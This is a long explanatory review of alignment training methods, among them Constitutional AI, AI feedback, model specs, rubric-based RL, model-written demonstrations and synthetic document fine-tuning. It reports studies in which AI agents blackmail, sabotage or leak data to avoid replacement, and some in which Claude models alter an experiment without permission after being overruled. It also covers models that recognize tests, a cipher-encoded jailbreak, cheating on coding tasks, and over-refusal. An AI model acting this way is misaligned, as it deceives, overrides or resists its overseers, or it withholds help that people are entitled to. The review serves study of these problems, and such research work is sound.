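Anthropic trained its early assistants to avoid harm by having crowd workers compare pairs of answers, and the workers often favored evasive ones. When asked about the best career path for a woman, one assistant replied that it was "unable to provide responses to this". *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the workers' judgments about harm with a short list of principles and a model that applied them.

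The starting model had been trained only to be helpful and would assist with almost anything. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it recommended going at a busy time and taking small items such as candy and batteries. The same model then critiqued and rewrote this answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random to guide the critique.

1. The model objected that it had given practical advice on committing a crime. Its new answer advised against theft and suggested food banks.
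2. It called the new answer perfect and changed almost nothing.
3. It complained that the answer did not say theft was illegal, although it did. The rewritten answer mentioned harm to others and asked the user not to commit a crime.
4. It decided that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, presumably because it had received the principle about children. The final answer says that stealing is wrong but no longer mentions the law.

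This example is fairly typical. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, asking for a revision without any critique worked almost as well.

The researchers then paired each revision with the original request, left out the principles, drafts and critiques, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the pairs. They had four revisions for each of 182,831 requests, or about 730,000 answers that no person wrote. A model also wrote about three quarters of the requests. The researchers included the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests as well, so that the new model would stay useful.

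The method works when a model has relevant knowledge that it fails to use. The helpful model had learned that theft is illegal and that food banks exist, but when asked for help with stealing, it mentioned these facts only after the principle prompted it to. After fine-tuning, the model gives the better answer without seeing the principle. Similarly, a developer could take a draft in which an AI agent responds to being replaced by threatening an engineer, and have a model rewrite it under the principle that humans make the final decision.

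### Turning comparisons into a reward

In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compares answers instead of rewriting them:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to the same harmful request.
2. A feedback model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
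3. The probabilities that the feedback model gives to A and B become a training label for a preference model.
4. RL trains the fine-tuned model to write answers that the preference model scores highly.

In a standard preference model, if the label gives response A a probability p of being better, training pushes the difference between the two responses' scores toward ln(p/(1 − p)). This target is about 1.1 for a probability of 75% and about 4.6 for 99%. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, and RL then produced extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60%, which keeps the target difference below about 0.4.

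People still judged helpfulness. The preference model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness as well as 182,831 AI comparisons of harm.

Crowd workers then compared 24 versions of the models in conversation. The model trained only on revisions was less harmful than the purely helpful model, but more harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. After the RL stage, it was less harmful than both. However, the researchers had told these workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human judgments had often rewarded evasion. The result doesn't show that AI judgments are better than human ones collected under the same instructions.

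*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that on three text tasks, people liked models trained on AI feedback about as much as models trained on human feedback. AI feedback also helped when it came from the same model that was about to be trained, so a model can learn something from its own judgments.

A stronger critic can make RL look more useful than it is. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) examined popular training recipes in which GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and the more capable GPT-4 graded the answers. Nearly all the improvement from RL came from this gap in capability. Training on demonstrations written by GPT-4, without RL, worked better. Grading is more attractive when no available model can write good demonstrations but one can recognize a good answer.

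Too much RL also made the constitutional models worse. They became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful requests. Telling the feedback model to avoid preachy or overreactive answers seemed to help.

### When the critic makes the same mistakes

A critic can't correct a mistake it doesn't recognize. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this is why Claude's preference model selected poor examples for honeypot scenarios. A model's training data includes many statements that helping a thief is wrong, but far less about how an AI agent should handle a secret it finds in its email.

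Tsui found that models, including Claude Sonnet 4, often miss errors in their own answers that they would catch in a user's message. So developers can show the critic a draft as if someone else had written it, but this won't help if the critic would have made the same mistake.

Using another model as the critic helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer too. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), different models' mistakes are also becoming more similar as their capabilities improve.

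Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of judges adds. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91 to 93% of answer pairs correctly on RewardBench, a general test. But they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)). The table compares this panel with others on the same test and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of answer pairs about safety.

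| Panel | Independent judges, general test | Majority correct, general test | Independent judges, safety test | Majority correct, safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| These three and 3 Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All 11 models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

Adding the small models made the panel more independent, because they shared few errors with the large ones, but it did not always make the panel more accurate. On the general test, the three leading models did best on their own. On the safety test, the mixed panel judged 10 more of the 300 pairs correctly than those three did, though no panel did well.

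Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying harmful answers, especially when they reasoned in writing. But the mistakes that remain may be harder to catch by asking another model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and ordinary language models made correlated errors as judges, even with each vendor's more capable models. Possible causes include overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not separate them.

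### Rules, reasons and human checks

If a critic misjudges an answer, the developers can try to write better principles rather than just more of them. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, using more principles made the revised answers more varied but not less harmful.

A detailed document can also contradict itself. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable values. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published model spec. All five broke the spec on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Some of these requests revealed conflicts between principles in the spec.

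The three AI judges in that study often disagreed about what the spec required, and any two gave the same verdict only about 70% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42. A model trained on such verdicts would learn one judge's interpretation or a mixture of several.

Judges can also agree on a bad interpretation. One rule in OpenAI's spec requires the model to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic safety advice in dangerous situations. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, found that AI judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Using those verdicts as a reward would have taught the model to withhold instructions that could save a life.

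*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) is partly a response to this problem. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one mostly explains the reasons for the behavior Anthropic wants. It gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic. A model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the user might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. The constitution keeps a few firm rules to prevent mistakes that would be especially harmful, such as helping with a biological weapon.

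Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training by having Claude draw on it to write conversations, answers and material about the document itself, and to rank possible answers. The part most relevant to an agent facing replacement says that Claude may disagree but should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because training is imperfect and Claude's values could be flawed without its knowing. A critic can apply this reason to situations that no rule mentions.

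But explanations also leave more to the critic's judgment, which is a disadvantage if the critic judges poorly. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on judgment makes behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. They say their present understanding is that explained values generalize better than unexplained rules.

Ahmed and colleagues, who are outside researchers, measured how well earlier models followed their developers' documents. They wrote 20 test requests for each statement in three documents and had each developer's own model judge the answers. Anthropic's model complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results. The researchers deliberately included difficult requests, and some of the judges' verdicts were as doubtful as those on CPR, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The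 study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models against Anthropic's 2023 constitution, so it provides no evidence about the 2026 version.

People can check a critic even when they could not have demonstrated the behavior themselves. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to measure how accurate the critics are and find which mistakes they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pairing of critic and model separately, since a critic may be fair to one model and too generous to another. For a rare behavior, the examples have to come from the rare situation, because a critic that does well on ordinary chat may still fail on honeypot scenarios.

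### Practice with a grading guide for each scenario

In June 2026, OpenAI published an experiment that took this approach further. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues had a language model write realistic scenarios and, for each one, a rubric listing what a good answer should do and avoid. They used these rubrics rather than applying general principles to every answer.

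Each scenario combines one of 15 traits with one of 12 domains, such as health, law or engineering. In one scenario, where the trait is planning for what could go wrong, a director wants the status lights on warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes. Changing the lights requires new firmware, and most of the 620 robots are busy. The rubric rewards a model for choosing the least risky option, limiting any update to a few robots that are charging and that the visitors will see, setting conditions for stopping, and stating the remaining risk.

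The researchers trained one model with RL on a mixture of 95% ordinary data and 5% trait scenarios. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. On new scenarios of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. Its score for corrigibility, a trait that includes accepting correction or shutdown, was also higher (0.47 versus 0.26) but still left much room for improvement.

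The more important test was whether the training helped elsewhere, and it mostly did. Across 53 separate evaluations of honesty, cheating, safety, health advice and related behavior, the trait-trained model scored an average of 9.1 percentage points better than the baseline. It did better on 44 of the evaluations, with a statistically significant improvement on 30, and was significantly worse on 3.

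To test transfer between domains, the researchers trained another model with trait scenarios only about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. On coding tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. In the opposite test, a model trained without health or science scenarios gave better health advice, including when graded against physicians' rubrics. Those rubrics are a useful check because people wrote them and the model had not trained on them.

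The rubrics seem to have caused the improvement. Training with the trait rubrics significantly improved the model on seven of ten representative evaluations, while training on the same scenarios with a reward for general helpfulness significantly improved it on none.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 24% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only cases where neither model refused. The trait-trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 evaluations used the same kind of scenarios as the training. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and on a test of covert misbehavior called anti-scheming it was only 0.002.

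The gains were also smaller on realistic requests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real ChatGPT traffic or other production use. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies an average gain of about 11 points on the other 37. The baseline may have had less room to improve on real requests, or the training may have worked best on artificial ones.

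Jagadeesh and colleagues had more encouraging results than Khursheed and colleagues, whose constitution training did not reduce harmful actions on the agentic misalignment evaluation. The two experiments used different models, data and tests, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not need to train their model on synthetic documents about the desired behavior first.

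They also tested whether the improvement would survive attempts to undo it. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.46 to 0.34. Both models improved by about the same amount when the prompt asked for careful medical advice, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions.

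Fine-tuning on bad medical advice did more damage. The trait-trained model's score on a health benchmark fell by 0.31, nearly as much as the 0.35 drop for a model that had not yet gone through RL. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other model. The comparison model had received no RL, so ordinary RL might have provided some or all of this protection.

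## Having a model write the demonstrations

Jagadeesh and colleagues used a rubric, which could reward a good answer only after the model had produced one. Developers can also have a model write good answers in advance and fine-tune on them. Anthropic used such examples to stop Claude models from attempting blackmail in its tests. Examples that only showed the AI doing the right thing helped surprisingly little, but those that also explained why it was right helped far more, even when the conversations were about people's problems rather than the AI's own.

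### From instruction to example

Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to accept its own replacement. The developer can create demonstrations in five steps:

1. A model invents scenarios. In one, an agent that schedules deliveries reads that another system will take over on Friday.
2. The developer adds an instruction that brings out the wanted behavior, such as objecting openly but leaving the decision to humans, and a model answers each scenario.
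3. A judge, usually another model, discards the answers in which the agent misbehaves.
4. The developer deletes the instruction from the remaining examples.
5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to give these answers without the instruction.

Let x be a scenario, c the instruction and y an answer. In step 2, the model writes y with probability p(y | c, x). In step 5, training reduces a loss that no longer contains c:

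loss = −ln p(y | x)

Suppose the model objects openly and then complies in 90% of its answers when given the instruction, but in only 20% without it. In training without the instruction, the part of the loss due to this choice starts at −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, for each example of the behavior. It falls to about 0.1 once the model behaves this way 90% of the time. If the model already did so 80% of the time before training, the loss would start at only about 0.2, and the model would have little left to learn from the example.

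Model-written demonstrations can contain traces of how they were produced. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model rewrites safety examples from another source in its own style, so that fine-tuning on them harms its reasoning less. Some of the rewrites comment on the rewriting task instead of answering the user, so the method filters those out in two stages.

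Developers can also repeat the procedure. In *STAR-S* (2026), a model writes examples of reasoning about safety rules, and a moderation model keeps those that refuse a harmful request or answer a harmless one. The fine-tuned model then writes the examples for the next round, but each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model. Some examples begin with flawed reasoning, which the model is given but not trained to produce, much like the harmful openings that Qi and colleagues used.

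### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how Melody Guan and colleagues used this procedure to teach safety rules to o1 and the company's other early reasoning models, without any answers written or labeled by people. They started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. For each safety-related request, they put the relevant rules into the system prompt and had the model reason in writing before it answered. They filtered the results with a reward model that was given the rules. They then deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the reasoning and the answers. Finally, they used RL with the same reward model to improve the reasoning.

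In Constitutional AI, the critic uses written principles, but the model trained on its revisions never sees them. In deliberative alignment, the reasoning refers to the rules, so the model learns to recall them and apply them to new requests. For example, a user sent o1 a message in a letter-substitution code and told it not to print the decoded text. The message asked how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police tracing them to the user. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, recognized the trick, and recalled the rule against helping people break the law. It then refused.

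OpenAI found that o1 avoided harmful answers better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. But unlike GPT-4o, o1 could reason at length before answering, so the comparison does not show how much the training on rules contributed.

*STAR-1* (2025) made the approach easier for others to copy. It drew on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write policies for eight categories of harm, then used them to create about 1,000 training examples. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way. The model answered safely every time when a harmful request appeared directly in its input, but 45% of its answers were unsafe when it had to piece the harmful goal together from scattered fragments. With SafePath, another safety method, 18% of answers were unsafe.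 An agent in the blackmail scenario also has to recognize the harm by itself.

### Near-copies of the blackmail test

In experiments published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on scenarios much like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of "synthetic honeypots", in which the system prompt gives an AI a strong goal and the situation offers an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing system or preventing its own shutdown. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of test scenario, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Before this training, it misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

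For the simplest dataset, the researchers had the model answer the scenarios without special instructions, and a judge removed every transcript in which it gave in to the temptation. Training on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts, about 30 million tokens, lowered the rate only to 15%, even though every transcript showed an AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test.

The researchers next tried seven instructions that encouraged better answers, again deleting the instruction before training. The best one asked the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and within established rules, and leave the final decision to humans. Training on the resulting answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and increasing the dataset from about 29 to 85 million tokens reduced it further, to about 1%. The results were similar when the researchers cut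 each dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the advantage did not come from having more examples.

Two of the published excerpts show the difference. In the excerpt produced without an instruction, an AI that diagnosed ship damage read staff emails suggesting that it sabotage a rival diagnostic system. It refused, but spent only one sentence on the ethical objection and most of its analysis on how the rival threatened its goals. In the excerpt produced with the best instruction, another AI had the chance to alter performance data that would decide its future. It noted that this would mean falsifying records. It also considered the performance measure unfair, so it planned to finish its assigned work, document the problem and object through the proper channels.

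Part of the result may be due to how much the model could learn from each set of answers. Claude Sonnet 4 already resisted the temptation in 78% of the test runs, so its own good answers probably contained little that was new to it. Answers written under the instruction differed more from what it would have written anyway, so it could learn more from them.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried replacing the good instruction with a bad one during training, rather than only deleting it. The bad instruction told the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals, but the answer it was trained on was still well behaved. They report that this reduced misbehavior further. Training this way gives the model practice at behaving well under the kind of pressure that the test applies.

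### Advice for people in dilemmas

A developer who trains a model on near-copies of a test can no longer use that test to find out how the model handles unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore created a "difficult advice" dataset of ordinary conversations. In each one, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks Claude what to do. Claude faces no temptation itself and takes no action. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypot tests as training on 85 million tokens of synthetic honeypots.

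The researchers generated the advice in six steps:

1. They divided Claude's constitution into sections that separate examples could address.
2. A model invented a difficult problem with fairly high stakes related to one section, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the system prompt and the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed and rewrote the draft.
5. Claude answered the user under an instruction that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
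6. A new instance of Claude read the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

In step 4, the researchers gave Claude detailed guidance. Too many of the invented users introduced themselves by name or explained their problem in long, orderly paragraphs, while real users tend to be brief and leave out context. Some system prompts described the model as having abilities or information it plainly lacked, so the model rejected the premise instead of dealing with the dilemma.

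The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for this work because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct in honeypot scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved in those scenarios, but when it wrote the demonstrations it was advising a person in a chat, which its safety training had covered well, and it had the relevant part of the constitution in its context.

In one published example, the user is responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of network capacity, a rule the company introduced after an automated response cut off power to 47,000 customers. Attackers are now exploiting the approval delay, and the user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20 or 25%.

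Claude declines to name a figure, explaining that it does not know the grid well enough and that the decision should involve the operations teams, executives and perhaps regulators. It then asks whether the company has fixed the causes of the earlier blackout, because if not, a higher threshold would only allow a bigger blackout. It suggests automating measures that are easy to reverse, and agreeing in advance on responses to known attacks so that other measures can be approved faster.

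In this conversation, Claude explains why people should keep control of an automated system even when that is inconvenient. Blackmail and the replacement of an AI don't come up, but the same reasons apply to an agent about to be replaced.

After training on such advice, a model in the blackmail scenario considered five options. It rejected blackmail because that would be manipulation to ensure its own survival. It decided against telling management about the affair because it was irrelevant to the technical decision. It considered objecting to the rushed schedule, but concluded that it should comply because the company's leadership had properly approved the plan.

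The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each dataset, averaged over the three kinds of test scenario.

| Training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Synthetic honeypots with the model's own good answers, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Synthetic honeypots with answers written under the best instruction, about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
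| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without rewriting the prompts (step 4) | 2% |
| Difficult advice without rewriting the answers (step 6) | 19% |

The 2% difference from leaving out the prompt rewriting was within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting of the answers removed nearly all of the benefit.

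### A perfect score on a familiar test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the model acted deceptively only twice in about 52,000 runs of the agentic misalignment tests. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations unlike its training.

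Their experimental models showed the same pattern. Besides the honeypot tests, the researchers used a broader assessment in which another model puts Claude into many invented situations and looks for misconduct. Training on synthetic honeypots did not reduce misconduct on this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, even though its dataset was much smaller.

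Many runs can't make up for a narrow test. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, as quoted by Willison, the suite consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios". Anthropic chose not to publish that model's full results because the model often remarked that it was being tested and the company did not trust its behavior to be representative. Kutasov and colleagues later counted Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first of a series of models with a perfect score on the evaluation. The score may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

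Anthropic tried to estimate how much this evaluation awareness contributed to Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behavior. The model never misbehaved in 100 synthetic honeypots, but in more than 80% of them it wrote that it might be in a test. The researchers then suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity that they associated with recognizing tests or fiction. With the most effective of these changes, the model misbehaved in 8 to 9% of the scenarios, compared with about 11% for an unmodified Claude Sonnet 4. In a similar experiment with research sabotage, Sonnet 4.5's rate rose only to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's was over 40%. Some of the improvement, but apparently not all of it, therefore depended on recognizing the test.

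The published blackmail scenarios have also become too familiar to distinguish current models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were tested on a blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario, and none took the harmful action. Each combination was run only three times, but the researchers concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios.

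Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such scenarios. In one, an AI agent on a research team has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. The project lead has heard the objection and decided to go ahead. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of five Claude models, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8. None of the models secretly sabotaged the experiment, but in 39 of the 100 runs they blocked or altered it without permission and told the team what they had done.

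This is much better than blackmail, but it still doesn't leave the decision to humans. The rate ranged from 2 runs in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and refined the scenario partly by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5, so these figures are not estimates of how often the models override people in real work.

### Reasons, better answers or more variety

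Kutasov and colleagues believe the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. By reasoning they mean the explanation the user can read, since none of these datasets included the hidden reasoning Claude can do before it answers. Their comparison of honeypot datasets supports this, but the instruction that brought out better reasons probably also changed other things, such as which options the AI considered and how well it chose among them. Even the answers written without an instruction contained some ethical reasons.

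The quality of the answers mattered. In the advice pipeline, the model that wrote the step 5 drafts had already been told to follow the constitution, and many of the drafts presumably gave reasons. Yet a model trained on these drafts misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no additional training. The final rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both. Separating these effects would require training one model on the final answers and another on the same answers with the reasons removed.

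There is less evidence that variety caused the good test scores. Well-written answers brought the rate down to about 1% even when every scenario was a near-copy of the test. Variety may matter more for behavior in unfamiliar situations, where the model trained on advice did best. But the advice differed from the honeypots in topics, format and the AI's role, and the published comparisons do not separate the effects of these differences.

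Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, isolated the effect of giving reasons in a simpler setting. They fine-tuned small open models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 answers to harmful requests. A language model had edited the answers to contain only a refusal, only the reasons for refusing, or both. An answer with only reasons might explain that blowing up a house is illegal and could kill people, without saying that the model can't help. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

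| Training answers | Answered harmless requests that sound dangerous | Helped with openly harmful requests | Helped with disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 48% | 3% | 25% |
| Refusal and reasons | 39% | 2% | 21% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 20% |

Adding reasons to the answers made the model somewhat safer against disguised requests, and the benefit was larger in Mistral-7B, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 27% to 16%. But when the answers also contained a standard refusal, the model did not learn from the reasons to recognize harmless requests. One model trained on both reasons and refusals refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Removing the refusal made the model much better at recognizing harmless requests but slightly less safe on another set of harmful ones, where the share that Llama helped with rose from 2% to 6%.

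Repetition was part of the problem. When Kim and Kim began every reasons-only answer with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless requests, down from 71%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Using 15 differently worded refusals instead of the standard one raised the share from 39% to 55%. Models also answered more of the harmless requests when they were trained on reasons that named the requested action (80%) than when they were trained on general warnings (66%). A developer who generates thousands of examples should therefore check them for stock phrases and for reasons that would fit any request. These experiments tested whether models answered or refused in chat, so they do not show that reasons have the same effect on an agent under pressure.

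Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work. They experimented mainly on small and medium-sized Claude models, and warn that other developers may get different results because of undocumented details in Anthropic's training. They also do not expect good demonstrations to prevent a model from learning to cheat if its RL environments reward cheating.

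## Documents and stories that describe the behavior

A model can also learn about a behavior from texts that describe it. In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), developers train a model on invented articles, stories and discussions about how an AI behaves and why, then fine-tune it on conversations. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reduced the rate of blackmail in their tests from 65% to 19% this way. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), a model trained on 230,000 such documents did no better on agent tasks than one trained without them. Other experiments suggest that documents help most when the rest of the training is consistent with them, and that they only partly replace demonstrations.

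### How documents change a model

Developers usually start with a base model, which has completed only pretraining. They train it to predict every word of the documents, as in pretraining, and then fine-tune it on conversations to teach it to answer as an assistant. Researchers call the training on documents midtraining when it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Suppose a model is trained on a magazine article in which Claude objected to a hasty replacement but left the decision to its operators. The model learns this as a fact about a character called Claude. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer as Claude, and the developers hope it will act on what it has learned about that character.

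Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail partly to what Claude had learned in pretraining, so text that resembles pretraining data seemed a good way to correct it. A document can also discuss a principle at length or narrate a character's thoughts, which is hard to do in a conversation.

To test whether the format mattered, researchers turned each set of documents into conversations in which a user asked about the assistant's values and the assistant answered with the document's content, lightly rephrased. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. They did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

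The researchers suggest that models learn most of their facts from documents, while chat data mainly teaches them how to use those facts. A model trained to state unfamiliar facts in chat may therefore learn that the assistant makes things up when asked about them. The researchers have not tested this explanation.

### Anthropic's pipeline

Thousands of documents about one constitution can easily become repetitive. Anthropic's pipeline therefore branches out before Claude writes anything:

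1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides each type into subtypes, for example a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress. This produces several thousand subtypes.
3. With the constitution in its context, Claude drafts documents for each subtype. It can write several in one session, which makes them more likely to differ.
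4. A new instance of Claude checks each draft against the constitution and rewrites it where necessary.
5. The researchers score the results for consistency with the constitution and keep only the good ones.

The model may learn anything the documents state, including mistakes, so the instructions forbid facts about the outside world that do not come from the constitution. Drafts can't cite experts, because the expert would either be invented or be a real person who never made the statement. They also leave out dates, authors' names and links. Characters in stories may have names, but Claude has to avoid its usual choices, such as Chen and Sarah.

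Some of the documents should be neutral toward the constitution or critical of it, as real writing about it would be. But anything they quote Claude as saying must be consistent with the constitution, because the model could otherwise learn that Claude behaves badly.

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of document. Some described Claude or other AIs following the constitution. Others claimed that if an AI follows the constitution in one respect, it also follows it in others. The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web formats or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution.

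They also used fiction. In a first experiment, they gave a base model the constitution followed by a statement that Claude had written a story about a superintelligent AI, then had the model write the story. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehavior in the honeypot scenarios, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

A later set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, depicted good mental health. The AI characters set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, while the narration described their thoughts and feelings. Adding these stories to the other documents cut blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological theme mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

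### Less blackmail with more documents

Training on a large set of constitutional documents, with an emphasis on positive stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, more than 300 million tokens of documents and stories reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%. Larger sets worked better up to 350 million tokens, the most the researchers tried, although the smaller sets also differed slightly in content.

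After training on the documents, these models received only generic chat training, so they improved without demonstrations of an agent declining to blackmail. A rate of 19% is still high compared with the roughly 1% that the same team achieved with ethical advice. The two results are not directly comparable, because the advice experiments started with a finished model that misbehaved less and averaged results across three kinds of scenario.

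A model could also memorize the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also answered open-ended questions better and blackmailed less often. This is encouraging, but larger sets of documents could have improved recall and behavior separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the model had not fully applied what it knew about Claude to itself.

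To test whether the effect survives RL, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on constitutional documents and then fine-tuned on either ordinary data, high-quality examples of harmless behavior, or conversations about Claude's values. All four then went through RL for harmlessness. The benefits of the documents and the better fine-tuning data lasted through RL, both on questions about the constitution and in a broader assessment of misconduct. This RL rewarded the same kind of behavior that the documents described, so it was an easier test than RL that rewards only solving problems.

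### Different values from the same fine-tuning

A demonstration usually has several possible explanations. An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie may value low prices, American products, or just the taste. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents to control which explanation a model learned.

Researchers wrote two model specs for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model. Both specs explained the same cheese preferences, one by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of the base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.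 Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to the agentic misalignment evaluation, using a spec about self-preservation. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should be wary of believing that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models trained first on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec, then on simple conversations, each with a single question and answer.

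In these tests, the model could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The table shows how often it misbehaved. The middle row gives the results for a version of deliberative alignment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

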